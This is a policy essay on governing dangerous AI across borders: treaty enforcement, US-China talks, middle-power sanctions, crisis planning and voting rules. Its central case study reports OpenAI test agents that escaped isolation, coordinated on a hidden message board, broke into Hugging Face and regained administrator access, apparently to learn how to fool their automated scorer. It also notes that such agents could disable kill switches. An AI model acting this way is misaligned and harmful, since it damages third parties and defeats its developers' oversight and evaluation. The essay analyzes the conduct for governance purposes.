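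However, Article XII does not make such attacks lawful. Its opening paragraph relies on self-defence and adds that superintelligence may require pre-emptive action. But a training run is not an armed attack under the existing law of self-defence, and members cannot change that law for a country that never signed. Such a country also cannot "violate" the draft's limits in any legal sense, because they do not bind it. The commentary's precedents include the Stuxnet malware, the 2025 strikes on Iran and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998. These are evidence that powerful states carry out such attacks, but many governments disputed the legality of the strikes on Iran and Iraq. The commentary also cites Chapter VII of the Charter, but the powers in that chapter belong to the Security Council.

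Members would have consented in advance, which raises the same dispute as the African Union's right to intervene in its member states. Article XII's promise not to retaliate would mainly have a political effect, making an attack on a third country safer for the attacker. If the United States attacked a data centre in a third country, China would have agreed not to treat the attack as aggression, and the United States could veto any condemnation in the Security Council.

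People who favour a treaty disagree about whether it needs force. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as it believes the other is doing the same. If political leaders understood that a race endangered them all, fear of the conflict it would cause might be enough to enforce the treaty. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the agreement to wartime alliances between rivals, such as Britain's with the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. On this view, some governments and companies will keep believing they can win the race, so threats will not deter them and the coalition has to make it impossible for them to succeed.

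The disagreement is mostly about what leaders will believe. *The Manhattan Trap* is persuasive about two governments that both expect a race to end in disaster, but less so about a single holdout that expects to win. The wartime comparison also has a weakness, which MIRI's essay partly concedes. Britain and the Soviet Union joined forces after Germany had attacked them both, whereas the United States and China do not yet agree that they have a common enemy.

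### What the United States and China have agreed so far

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments began something much smaller, a series of talks on AI. Their officials met shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) calls this their first AI dialogue, although officials had met once under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. By the end of Xi's visit on 25 September, the two sides had agreed to continue the talks and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

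In its announcement, the White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would qualify or what information each side would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country would be a likely reason to use it. He added that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Congress had not passed such a reporting law when the two sides announced the channel.

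On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again nine days later in Shenzhen, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that uses AI. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had affirmed human control only over the decision to use nuclear weapons. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the new understanding appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

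Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would adopt "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details, as WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported. It is unclear whether officials also held a formal session of the dialogue in Shenzhen. The two presidents expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

MIRI's *Summary* describes a path to its agreement that can be compared with these steps. The two countries would first promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and start tracking chips at home. Next they would open secure channels between senial officials and notify each other before major training runs. They would negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them only after that. The incident channel belongs to the second stage, but the governments have not announced that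 they will count chips or give advance notice of training runs. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

These announcements don't give either government power over the other's developers, or create a body that could have it. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought September's modest results might already be close to the limit of what the relationship would allow. The talks suggest that the US government objects much less to a bilateral arrangement than to a global one, since Trump kept denouncing "globalist regulation" while in Shenzhen. That makes MIRI's choice of founding members look more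 realistic than it did in 2025, but its proposed ban looks no more realistic. The arrangement also offers nothing to third countries. If an American agent broke into another Australian portal, the channel would not oblige the US government to tell Australia.

### A treaty that starts without either superpower

The middle-power proposal is for countries that can neither win a race to superintelligence nor stop one alone. Their easiest course is to side with a superpower and hope that it still respects their independence after it wins. The proposal calls this bet the "Vassal's Wager", and it also fails if the winner loses control of its AI. The alternative is for middle powers to act together to stop everyone, including their allies, from racing.

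The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. The European Union has roughly 17% of world output at market exchange rates but less than 6% of the population. India has nearly 18% of the population and about 4% of output, so the two together could narrowly meet both thresholds. Without India or China, the founders would need many populous countries, such as Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil. The population threshold therefore prevents a small group of rich countries from claiming to act for the world, and it gives India great influence over whether the agreement takes effect.

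Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If a country pursued dangerous AI research outside an agreed verification system, penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases members could claim a right of self-defence, because the agreement would treat the most dangerous research as an imminent threat tantamount to an armed attack. The proposal cites the monitoring articles of MIRI's draft as an example of such a verification system. The two plans are therefore compatible, since MIRI's draft sets rules for chips and training runs and the middle-power plan is a way to press the superpowers into accepting such rules.

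Members would set the red lines and matching penalties in advance and impose the penalties together. This is the plan's best feature, because no host state would have a veto, and a country that crossed a line would find it harder to single out one member for retaliation. But the outline of the proposal does not specify who would establish that a line had been crossed, by what majority and on what evidence, or who would review the finding. Members would also have no inspectors in American or Chinese laboratories, so they would have to rely on leaks, satellite images and whatever their intelligence services could learn.

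Governments have tried automatic sanctions before. Article 16 of the League of Nations Covenant required members to immediately cut off trade with any member that went to war in breach of the Covenant. But in 1921, members agreed that each government would decide for itself whether a breach had occurred. After Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, about 50 countries imposed sanctions but left out oil, partly because the United States, which had never joined the League, could still supply it. They lifted the sanctions in July 1936, after Italy had conquered the country.

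The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a better mechanism, under which UN sanctions would return 30 days after a party complained of a serious breach unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto therefore could not block their return. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, although Russia and China refused to recognise them. An AI coalition could similarly let an expert panel's finding trigger the next penalty unless a large majority of members voted against it.

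Harsher penalties are harder for members to justify legally. Members may restrict chip exports and AI imports if they stay within the exceptions in their trade agreements. Complete isolation would break many agreements at once, and the law of countermeasures would not excuse isolating the United States if it had only stayed out of the treaty and allowed a training run.

The self-defence clause would be the weakest part legally. States can develop the meaning of the UN Charter through shared practice, but only if that practice is generally accepted, and acceptance by countries with a fifth of the world's people and output is not enough. An attack on American or Chinese data centres would also fail the 2001 criterion of reasonable prospects, because it could start a war.

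### Could Washington pick the coalition apart?

The proposal assumes that members would share the burden of retaliation. In an online discussion of the plan, a critic replied that the United States could press members one at a time and make leaving early look attractive to each. One of the proposal's authors agreed that this was a good point and that the first version had not addressed it. The author suggested very heavy penalties for leaving, but thought the plan ultimately depended on members' conviction. In the author's view, Washington could easily buy off a government with shallow motives, but would struggle to tempt leaders who believed that, at best, an American superintelligence would dismantle their state.

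Heavy penalties for leaving would also make governments more reluctant to join. It would be better if members stayed because they believed in the treaty, but that belief would have to survive elections in every important member state, and companies would have to share it. When the United States withdrew from the Iran deal in 2018, the EU wanted to keep trading with Iran and made it illegal for European companies to comply with certain American sanctions. Most large companies left Iran anyway because the American market mattered more to them, so Washington did not have to persuade any European government to change its policy.

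The same critic argued that American or Chinese leaders would accept enormous economic losses for a chance at a decisive advantage if they believed superintelligence was two to five years away. The author thought this reasonable, but answered that harsh economic measures might at least slow the programmes and give middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent. This reply is unconvincing because few middle powers have nuclear weapons and the Charter forbids threatening force as well as using it.

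A coalition would be harder to break up if it began with measures that each member had reason to keep even when others left. Dropping an embargo on the United States would save a government money at once, whereas dropping a requirement for safety tests on models sold in its own market would expose its people to whatever the tests would have caught. Middle powers could sign an agreement on common tests, shared results and joint suspension of models that fail, without waiting for a fifth of the world to join. The agreement would not stop a training run in Texas, but the United States would find it harder to pressure members into leaving.

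## Who has the knowledge and the means to act in time?

A treaty body could have all the legal powers it needed and still fail because it learned of a danger too late or had no means of switching the system off. The capacity to act in time has four parts, which different people hold.

1. Detecting a danger. Developers are best placed to do this because they keep the records of what their models do. Victims see only what reaches their own systems. A cloud company can see how much computing power a customer uses, but usually not what the customer's model is doing with it.
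2. Judging the evidence. This takes people who can run the model and read its records, and most of them work for developers. Some government institutes and non-profit groups have the skills, but outside the EU they generally need the developer's permission.
3. Reaching a decision. A developer's managers can decide within the hour. A host state can decide quickly if its law gives some official the power, and other governments can decide about their own markets.
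4. Having something to switch off, withhold or block. The developer can stop the model, a cloud company can disconnect the computers, and the host state's police can seize them. Chip suppliers can withhold hardware for later models. Everyone else can do little more than keep a system out of their own networks.

### The attack on Hugging Face, day by day

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. The agents found ways around both barriers. About 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates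 AI models. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release, though its commercial model GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

The dates below come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI | Staff investigated an alert about an earlier ExploitGym run and advised that it did not have to stop. |
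| 5–7 July | OpenAI | Staff took a compromised server offline, blocked the weaknesses they had found and resumed cyber tests. |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents | The agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face | The company stopped the intrusion, reported it to law enforcement and disclosed it publicly, without knowing whose model was responsible. |
| 17 July | OpenAI | As a customer of Hugging Face, OpenAI asked whether the breach had affected its own data. |
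| 19 July | OpenAI | A new alert led staff to another ExploitGym run. |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Staff linked the agents to the breach, told Hugging Face and began containment. |
| 21 July | OpenAI | The company publicly disclosed its models' role. |
| 25 July | OpenAI | The company stopped all training and use of the experimental model. |
| 29 July | OpenAI | Staff shut down one more version from the same model family. |

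Hugging Face's own record starts earlier. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. This reconstruction probably includes the agents' preparations.

Hugging Face protected itself within days, but it could not stop the agents at their source. OpenAI could, but took nine days from the start of the break-in to realise that its agents were responsible. During that time, on 19 July, agents running a different internal model used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to part of OpenAI's research systems.

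Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI says that in early July its incident response leaders did not understand the message board's significance. Good logs were therefore not enough, because the people who understood them also had to reach someone with the authority to stop the test.

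### What outsiders could see

Hugging Face had the attack logs, but the safety filters of the commercial models it tried first could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company turned to the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours work that would usually take days. A government investigating an AI attack would need a capable model of its own for the same reason.

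Even so, Hugging Face could not tell from the logs whose agents they were. It found out on 20 July, when OpenAI discovered stolen credentials during its own investigation and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also come across the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies had to compare records to be confident they were investigating the same incident.

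OpenAI then invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study the agents' behaviour. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August, and received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, plus more than 70,000 messages and files. Few outside investigators have had that much access to a developer's records.

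But OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded its handling of the incident. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The investigators also had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, which they describe as often unreliable.

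The extra access changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face had concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI (2026) said the same in its first public statement. After reading the agents' reasoning, METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. A regulator deciding whether a model is safe to restart would need to know this, because hiding the solutions better would not stop agents that were trying to fool the scorer.

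American legislators had less access than METR. On 31 July, ten days after OpenAI's announcement, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to Altman to request a briefing. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the American think tank IAPS, points out that policymakers and the public depended on voluntary disclosure to learn about the incident.

### What safety institutes can test

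Several governments have set up their own institutes to test AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks or help people make biological and chemical weapons. It also tests how well they work without supervision and how easily users can get around their safeguards.

The British institute, a government body, had already measured the dangerous cyber abilities of one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's July statement cited the institute's finding that such models were increasingly able to sustain complex cyber operations. The other model, which was experimental and did most of the damage, was used by only a few OpenAI employees. Testing before release does not cover a model that its developer never intends to release.

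The institute has no legal power to demand a model or halt its development. It depends on agreements with developers, who decide which versions it may test and when. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also relies on voluntary agreements and is part of a standards agency that does not regulate companies. Either body can warn its government, which would need some other law to act. The UN's scientific panel cannot test models at all. The main exception is the EU's AI Office, which can compel an evaluation.

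Money is a further limit. According to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, Britain gave its institute £100 million over two years, less than major private laboratories spend in a week.

The US government may be able to act faster through export controls than through its testers. Export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 model offline for 18 days in June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Anthropic restored the model after adding a filter against one technique for finding software vulnerabilities. If this account is right, a host state can already get a commercial model taken offline without a new AI law. But export controls govern what leaves the country or reaches foreigners, so they would be harder to use against an experiment inside an American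 laboratory.

### How long do governments take?

Governments can vote quickly. The Security Council condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened, 2 August 1990, and imposed sanctions four days later. Everyone knew who had invaded, which helped. On 16 July 2026, by contrast, nobody could have told the Council which developer to stop. By the time somebody could have, four days later, OpenAI was already shutting the test down.

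Governments take much longer to act together when inspectors first have to uncover the facts. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency then found that Iran had broken its obligations. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) stress that the agency can inspect and report but has to leave any action to the Security Council and individual states. The Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006, and Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its programme.

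A body that works by consensus can also stop functioning when one member stays away. The United States and Russia settled questions about their New START nuclear arms treaty in a joint commission. Russia stopped attending after October 2021, and the US State Department did not formally report a violation until January 2023. The two-member council in MIRI's draft treaty would be vulnerable to the same tactic.

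About five weeks after OpenAI identified its agents in the Hugging Face attack, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers. The Security Council met on AI safety about nine weeks after the identification. Neither body played any part in ending the attack. But neither was trying to stop a system that was still spreading, so these intervals don't show how fast they could act in an emergency.

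### Chips: strong leverage that works slowly

Governments that cannot reach a developer's computers may still be able to restrict its supply of new ones. Nvidia in California designs most of the chips used for frontier AI, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC depends on ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Although the Netherlands hosts no leading frontier developer, the Dutch government can therefore affect the whole industry through export licences. Under American pressure, the government has kept ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019.

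Using this leverage against an American developer would be much harder. ASML needs American parts, including light sources made in San Diego, and Taiwan relies on American weapons for its defence. The United States also claims authority over many foreign products made with American technology. Each of these governments could hurt the others, so none could impose an embargo without risking harm to itself. A Dutch embargo on TSMC would also harm every company that buys TSMC's chips, including careful developers.

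Withholding a lithography machine affects only the chips a factory would have made with it, often a year or more later. Withholding finished chips works sooner, but a developer keeps the ones it already has, which can run for years. A company three weeks into a three-month training run could finish it under a complete embargo. In July 2026, an embargo would not have stopped agents on computers that OpenAI was already using. ASML can reportedly disable its machines remotely, but doing so would stop a factory's production and leave existing chips running.

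Cloud companies can act much faster because they can disconnect a customer in minutes. But the biggest are American, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google all develop frontier models or have invested in companies that do. They would have to act against their own interests, usually without being able to see what the customer's model was doing.

Wilkinson and colleagues suggest investing in chips with a "call-home" function, which would report where and how a customer uses them. Such chips do not yet exist at scale. If they also had a remote off switch, governments could act against systems that were already running. But hackers would try to take control of the switch, and few governments would willingly buy chips that another government could turn off.

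### Preparing for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues published their paper in March 2026, before the summer's incidents. They think that binding global rules for AI may become politically possible only after a crisis, and that governments should prepare now so they do not have to improvise. Wilkinson and colleagues make four main proposals:

1. Crisis mandates. Governments would give their safety institutes a formal role in emergencies, with the money and political backing to perform it. The institutes' international network could host rapid-response teams that work across borders.
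2. Triggers agreed in advance. Each government would define the conditions under which its emergency powers start automatically. Officials could then demand data, temporarily restrict a system and contact other countries, subject to control by the courts.
3. Ready-made treaty texts. Diplomats would agree on core obligations and "red lines" beforehand, and draft the rest in separate parts that they could combine to suit the crisis.
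4. Technical means of shutdown. Developers would build in "circuit breakers", which interrupt dangerous outputs, and "kill switches", which stop or pause a whole system.

The treaty proposal has a precedent in the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which governments agreed to phase down certain refrigerant gases. American diplomats had drafted the text years before it was politically possible to adopt it. Similarly, governments adopted conventions on early warning and assistance within five months of the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, partly because they could already negotiate through the International Atomic Energy Agency.

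The response to the 2008 financial crisis is the main model for strong crisis institutions. Central banks and finance ministries already had the experts and emergency powers to rescue banks, and the crisis hurt all the major economies at once. Regulators later introduced a scoring system, similar to the proposed triggers, under which banks automatically face stricter supervision once they become important enough. But poorer countries had little say in the new rules, although the crisis had hurt them too.

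In May 2017, WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Some British hospitals shut down their systems because central advice had not come early enough. That evening, a security researcher stopped the spread by registering an internet address that the program checked before it ran. He needed no authorisation because anyone could register the address. Britain later strengthened its arrangements for cyber emergencies, but the attack led to little international governance.

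Wilkinson and colleagues cite COVID-19 as a warning. The pandemic killed millions of people, yet governments argued over its origin, competed for vaccines and let the World Health Organization coordinate very little. The researchers conclude that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when its causes are clear, experts have authority, suitable institutions already exist and it harms all the major powers equally.

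That last condition is troubling when applied to AI. An accident that disabled hospitals only in Malawi would probably not meet it, so the plan might not protect the people least able to protect themselves. The attack on Hugging Face did not meet it either, because an American developer had harmed a single company.

The proposals also have practical weaknesses. An automatic trigger works only if someone reports the triggering event. On 27 June OpenAI's staff knew about the unusual activity and decided that the test could continue, so a government trigger would not have helped unless the law had required them to report it. Emergency powers, like other national powers, do not extend beyond the country's borders.

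Kill switches need to be out of the system's reach. OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to some of the systems that were supposed to contain them, and agents with that access might be able to disable a switch kept on those systems. A developer's switch also has no effect on copies that other people run. The switch is therefore least reliable when the developer has lost control, which is when outsiders would most need it.

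Wilkinson and colleagues propose ready-made treaties, an approach they call "second-best". Governments would settle compliance in general terms and postpone enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty. These are the hardest questions, and the ones on which the United States refuses to accept global authority. A finished draft would still save weeks of work on definitions and reporting, and governments can prepare one without American consent.

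Giving safety institutes a crisis mandate is the most useful of the four proposals, but only if the mandate includes a legal right of access to developers' models. If access depends on voluntary agreements, developers might be less willing to show their models to an institute that can order a halt.

### Those who can act fastest judge their own case

OpenAI shut down ExploitGym within a day of linking its agents to the attack, and no outside body could have acted as quickly. But in June it had decided on its own to let a worrying test continue. There is no public evidence that the staff who made that decision acted in bad faith, but even honest employees may underestimate a danger when stopping would delay their company's research.

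The host state has a similar conflict of interest. The US government could send investigators into a Californian laboratory far sooner than anyone else, but it regards American leadership in AI as a national goal. If American officials found an American model safe, their finding would reassure few people in China, and perhaps few in an allied country such as Australia.

The General Assembly has no such stake in one developer's success, but it would depend on developers, host states and victims for its facts. A coalition of middle powers would largely depend on the same sources.

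Outside investigators can narrow this gap, though working by invitation puts pressure on them too. METR acknowledged that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. METR has since documented 44 incidents of AI agents misbehaving and wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It also wants these researchers to be able to run the models and analyse the training data. If developers refuse, only a government with power over them can compel that access.

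A law could also require developers to search their own records promptly after a victim reports an attack by unidentified AI agents. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it asked, as a customer, whether its data was safe. If OpenAI had checked that day whether its own agents were responsible, it might have begun containment three days earlier.

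## Is authorisation by a smaller body better than waiting for global agreement?

A veto in the UN Security Council may be a decision not to act. If so, the governments that wanted action have lost a vote, and a smaller body has no failure to correct. The Charter's drafters deliberately gave five countries a veto. In *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), Buchanan and Keohane cite the political scientist Inis Claude, who in 1962 compared the veto to a fuse in an electrical circuit. Claude thought the world is safer if the Council cannot act when the great powers are in sharp conflict.

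### Who may call a veto a failure?

Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, faced this question before the invasion of Iraq. On 7 March 2003 he advised that Britain and the United States could not ignore a Security Council veto by calling it unreasonable, according to *Advice on the legal basis for military action*, a chapter of the Iraq Inquiry's report. The UN Charter does not require a permanent member to have good reasons for a veto. Goldsmith added that it would be hard to show that a French veto was unreasonable anyway if world opinion was mostly against the war.

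Supporters of waiting can add that every government that loses a vote thinks the other side was unreasonable. If the losers may decide for themselves whether a veto was unreasonable, the veto protects nobody, and Russia or China could lead the next coalition to claim the exception. A rule against acting without the Council would leave some dangerous AI systems running, but everyone could see when a government broke it.

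The case for acting is that a veto shows only that one government objects, and that government may host the company. Blocking outside action also leaves the decision with the developer, which answers to fewer people than any coalition of governments. In a later paper, Buchanan and Keohane argue that the Council can be legitimate without the exclusive right to decide. In their view, if an institution repeatedly fails at one of its main tasks, obstructs others who attempt it and is unlikely to reform, others may try to build a better one, as long as they have a reasonable chance of success and a low risk of making things worse. Their argument concerns atrocities such as the Rwandan genocide, and it applies less well to AI because nobody appears to have asked the Council to stop a dangerous system.

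Counting votes is one way to tell whether the Security Council has decided against action or has failed to decide. If a draft resolution wins at least nine of the fifteen votes and only the host state votes against it, most of the Council has judged the action justified and an interested party has blocked it. If the draft wins fewer than nine, the Council has decided against it. This test would take the judgment away from the governments that want to intervene, though it would not make their action legal. The United States and Britain would have failed it over Iraq because they invaded without a Council majority, as JURIST's *UK entry into Iraq War not justified* (2016) reports.

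Michael Kratsios's argument that only national legislatures are accountable would rule out both the Council and a coalition. Its strongest point is that Americans can vote out members of Congress who cripple a useful company or let a dangerous one continue. They cannot vote out a coalition's officials, so those officials may be less careful with American interests. However, Congress is not accountable to people abroad. The argument also allows outside action that a legislature has approved in advance. If the US Senate consented to a treaty that let other countries act in defined cases, Americans' own representatives would have made the decision.

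### Five bodies that can make mistakes

Suppose five bodies, such as the EU and the African Union, each judge whether a proposed corrective action is justified. Each has a 10% chance of approving an unjustified action and a 20% chance of refusing a justified one. Assume for now that their mistakes are independent, so one body's error does not make another's more likely.

If any one of the five bodies may authorise action alone, an unjustified action goes ahead unless all five refuse it. The probability that all five refuse is $0.9^5 = 0.59$, so at least one body wrongly approves in 41% of cases. If all five must agree, a justified action goes ahead with probability $0.8^5 = 0.33$, so the rule blocks justified action in 67% of cases.

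A rule of three out of five does much better on both counts. It approves an unjustified action only if at least three bodies err. There are ten possible groups of three, so the probability that exactly three err is $10 \times 0.1^3 \times 0.9^2 = 0.0081$. Adding the probabilities that four err, $5 \times 0.1^4 \times 0.9 = 0.00045$, and that all five err, $0.1^5 = 0.00001$, gives 0.00856, or about 0.9%. The same method for wrongful refusals gives $0.0512 + 0.0064 + 0.00032 = 0.05792$, or about 5.8%.

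These error rates are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. The effect of the voting rule also depends on how many bad proposals there are. Suppose 10 out of 100 proposed actions are justified. If any one body can authorise action, about 37 unjustified actions go ahead along with the 10 justified ones. If three of the five must agree, about 9 justified actions and fewer than one unjustified action go ahead. Unanimity prevents nearly every unjustified action but allows only about 3 of the 10 justified ones.

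The 41% figure is an example of the unilateralist's curse, described in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). When several people can each take a step that affects everyone, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens. In the paper's model, the agents are unselfish, and each estimates the step's value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. If the true value is one standard deviation of that error below zero, a single agent wrongly acts 16% of the time, but with four agents, at least one acts about half the time.

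A veto produces the reverse problem, because the most pessimistic member can stop everyone from acting. Bostrom and colleagues call this unilateral spoiling and give the Security Council as an example. They accept that some vetoes reflect national interest, which their model leaves out.

Adding self-interest to the five-body example strengthens the case for a majority rule. If one body always refuses to protect its own company, a unanimity rule blocks every action, while a three-of-five rule blocks only 18% of justified ones. If one body always approves to damage a rival, a rule that allows any single body to authorise action lets every action through, while a three-of-five rule lets through 5% of unjustified ones.

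Where no vote is possible, Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each agent should demand better evidence before acting. In one version of their model, an agent who is the only one able to act should do so whenever it estimates that the value of acting is above zero. With two agents, the threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations, and with four, to 1. A government considering acting alone to disable a foreign AI system should ask why other governments with the same power and similar evidence have held back.

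Bostrom and colleagues also discuss who should vote. A vote among those able to act is easy to organise, but it leaves out the people the action would affect and countries that never built the means to act because they thought it was a bad idea. It may also include a country that intends to go ahead whatever the result, and the others could reasonably exclude that country. For AI, a vote among those able to cut off chips or cloud services would involve only a few rich countries.

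### Is acting alone always a curse?

Bostrom and colleagues concede that their advice might have done harm in the past. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, though most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, uses this concession to defend acting alone. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember unilateral successes better than failures, and that past societies may have been too deferential for other reasons.

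Armstrong's (2016) *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* accepts the mathematics behind the curse, but Armstrong thinks institutions often limit the damage. For example, a chemist can propose a drug of uncertain safety because later trials will probably reveal its dangers. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and says future AI fits all three categories.

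The curse also applies to developers. If five laboratories could each release a dangerous model, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe, the chance that at least one would release it is again 41%. Governments that wait for global agreement therefore leave the decision to the most optimistic laboratory. Forbidding outsiders to intervene unilaterally prevents rash interventions, but it doesn't stop a laboratory from rashly releasing a dangerous model.

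### When everyone makes the same mistake

The advantage of voting shrinks when the voters rely on the same source. Before the Iraq war, an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, invented a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories. German intelligence passed his claims to the Americans, and Secretary of State Colin Powell presented them to the Security Council in February 2003. Governments that believed Powell added no independent confirmation.

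Voting theorists sometimes model such a source as an "opinion leader" outside the group who influences the voters. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates that model into standard measures of correlation. In a simple version, all five bodies follow the source together half the time and judge independently the other half. The source has the same error rates as each body. The correlation between any two bodies' mistakes is then 0.5, which changes the results as follows.

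| Approvals needed | Unjustified action approved, independent errors | Justified action blocked, independent errors | Unjustified action approved, correlation of 0.5 | Justified action blocked, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.03% | 25% | 10% |
| 2 of 5 | 8% | 0.7% | 9% | 10% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% | 5.4% | 13% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 26% | 5.0% | 23% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% | 5.0% | 44% |

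With correlated errors, a majority approves six times as many unjustified actions as before. Requiring five approvals instead of three hardly reduces that number but blocks far more justified actions. If the bodies always followed the shared source, every rule would perform like a single body, with error rates of 10% and 20%. In the earlier example of 100 proposals, a majority with half-shared evidence would authorise about 9 justified actions and 5 unjustified ones.

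Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured error correlations in 28 language models that checked facts, code and other material. Asking the same model again added almost nothing, and even open models from different families had correlations of about 0.6 on the study's measure. With that correlation and the error rates used here, the paper's formula implies that a majority vote would still wrongly approve about 5% of unjustified actions and block about 14% of justified ones, however many bodies took part.

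Governments' judgments may be more or less correlated than those of language models. But governments that use similar AI models to examine a developer's logs could repeat the models' shared mistakes. Li and Hai also show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than it looks if voters are more likely to share errors about bad proposals than about good ones.

According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), a group whose voters tend to make opposite mistakes can be right more often than a group of independent voters, because one voter's error cancels another's. A coalition of American allies therefore has a practical reason to involve a government that doesn't share their intelligence sources or their suspicions. India's agreement, based on its own technicians' tests, would be worth more than that of a sixth ally that had read the same briefing as the other five.

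### Penalties for being wrong in either direction

Buchanan and Keohane's 2004 scheme is meant to make governments more careful about using preventive force by giving them something to lose. Preventive force is military action against a harm that is neither under way nor imminent.

1. Contract. A state that proposes to use force signs a contract with a diverse group of states, as a condition of authorisation.
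2. Evidence. It presents its case to the Security Council and agrees in advance to an impartial review.
3. Review. After the action, an impartial body checks whether the state's claims were accurate and its force proportionate.
4. Penalties. The intervening state faces sanctions if its action was unjustified, and the states that opposed it face sanctions if it was justified.
5. Second forum. If the Council blocks the action, the state can take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar procedures for review.

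Buchanan and Keohane propose safeguards against some obvious ways of cheating. A powerful state might promise compensation and then refuse to pay, so it could deposit the money beforehand, as Iran and the United States did when they settled the hostage crisis in 1981. A permanent member of the Security Council might veto the review of its own war, so the Council could agree in advance to treat votes on the review as procedural and so not subject to veto. A state that had occupied a country without justification would lose much of its control over the occupation.

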